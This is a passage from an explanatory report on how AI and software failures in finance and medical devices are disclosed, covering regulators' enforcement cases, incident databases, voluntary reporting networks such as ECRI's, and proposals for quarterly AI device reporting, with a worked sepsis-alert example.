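The companies have an interest in these findings, but they often have the best data. In the earlier analysis of 266 reports, manufacturers filed 241 and hospitals 11. Independent checking falls mainly to the FDA, whose capacity has shrunk. Former and current staff told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for testing AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025.

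### What the public can learn about finance

Bank supervisors keep individual incident reports confidential. DORA requires the EU's financial authorities to publish yearly totals, but these combine failures of every kind of computer system. The public mostly learns about a particular failure when a company discloses it, a journalist discovers it or an authority takes action.

Equifax, which supplies credit scores to American lenders, sent out wrong scores for about three weeks in March and April 2022 because of a coding error. The company said the error had moved fewer than 300,000 people's scores by 25 points or more. Many borrowers could learn of the error only from press reports months later. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over several failings, including this one. Neither computer-incident rule in the table was designed to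 ensure that those borrowers were told their scores had been wrong.

Wells Fargo disclosed in 2018 that a calculation error in its software, dating back to 2010, had led it to wrongly deny mortgage relief to about 870 customers, 545 of whom lost their homes. Affected borrowers sued, and the bank settled. The software was conventional, but a learned model could make the same kind of mistake unnoticed, because each customer would see only an ordinary refusal.

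In 2022 the same bureau fined Hello Digit $2.7 million because its savings algorithm, which moved money out of customers' current accounts, caused overdrafts that the company had promised to prevent. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI lending model disadvantaged groups including Black and Hispanic applicants.

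These cases, like the SEC's account of Knight Capital, give more detail about causes than most device reports do, but they are a poor guide to how often AI fails in finance. Authorities usually act when they believe a firm broke the law, so a bank that found and fixed a bad model within a week would rarely appear among them. Orders also come late, and many settlements leave the firm's responsibility undecided.

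Public databases have a different bias, towards incidents that make the news. The AI Incident Database collects incidents largely from news coverage, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks news reports automatically. Journalists are more likely to cover deepfakes and strange chatbot replies than a loan priced two percentage points too high. Banks have a better private source in ORX, an association whose members pool anonymous records of losses from failed processes and systems. But these records cover the banks' own losses, so they would contain little about creditworthy applicants whom a score wrongly rejected.

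### Voluntary reporting

Staff can also report problems that the law does not cover. In August 2026 ECRI expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). By November it had begun to receive reports of AI errors, according to Health Data Management. The network lets clinicians flag particular incidents and is separate from ECRI's monitoring project for the FDA.

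Voluntary reports are most useful for near misses. Suppose a nurse notices that very sick patients are getting low sepsis scores and examines them anyway. Nobody is harmed, so the hospital has no legal duty to report the event. If it does report the lactate fault, every other hospital that uses the alert can check its own units the same day. The warning is useful even if nobody knows how common the fault is.

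People are more willing to report if they do not expect punishment. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Similarly, a 2005 US law prevents much of what hospitals tell recognised patient safety organisations, including one run by ECRI, from being used in lawsuits. But this confidentiality means that patients and other buyers may never see the details.

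A voluntary reporting network has no count of how often AI systems are used, so a rise in reports after August 2026 may mean only that more people have heard of the network.

### Proposals for reports designed for AI

Babic and colleagues want device makers to send the FDA an update every three months if there is something new to report. The update would cover major changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how well the device works for different groups. They also suggest clear labels stating which patients a device was tested on, because some reported malfunctions turned out to be user errors.

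Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that hospitals and developers track harm and near misses per exposure, which would supply the missing count of uses. They also want staff to review serious events immediately and the combined figures periodically. They see only limited evidence so far that such governance reduces patient harm, so they think hospitals should treat it as something to test.

One objection is that nobody has defined a "substantial" change. Babic and colleagues accept this and suggest that makers report too much instead of too little, but extra reports may not help an agency that has lost reviewers. They also want deaths and serious injuries to be independently investigated before reports are filed. This would make the records more accurate, but an investigation could easily take longer than the 30 days the law allows. A short first report followed by a full one, as DORA requires,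 seems a better way to get both speed and accuracy.

Makers can also fairly object that only hospitals see patient outcomes. Publishing the figures could penalise careful makers, since those that look harder for errors will report more of them. Requiring every maker to use the same review method would reduce this problem.

Suppose 20 hospitals like the one in the example share their results with the supplier. In three months they would see about 1,800 sepsis cases and, at 85% sensitivity, the alert should miss about 270. Chance would rarely change that number by more than 30. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the alert would miss about 360, and the supplier would see the problem in a single quarterly report even though none of the 90 extra misses looked like a malfunction. Clinicians would have to review all 1,800 records to produce that report. At 20 minutes each, this would take 600 hours, or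 30 per hospital, and the law would have to specify whether the supplier or the hospitals paid for this time.
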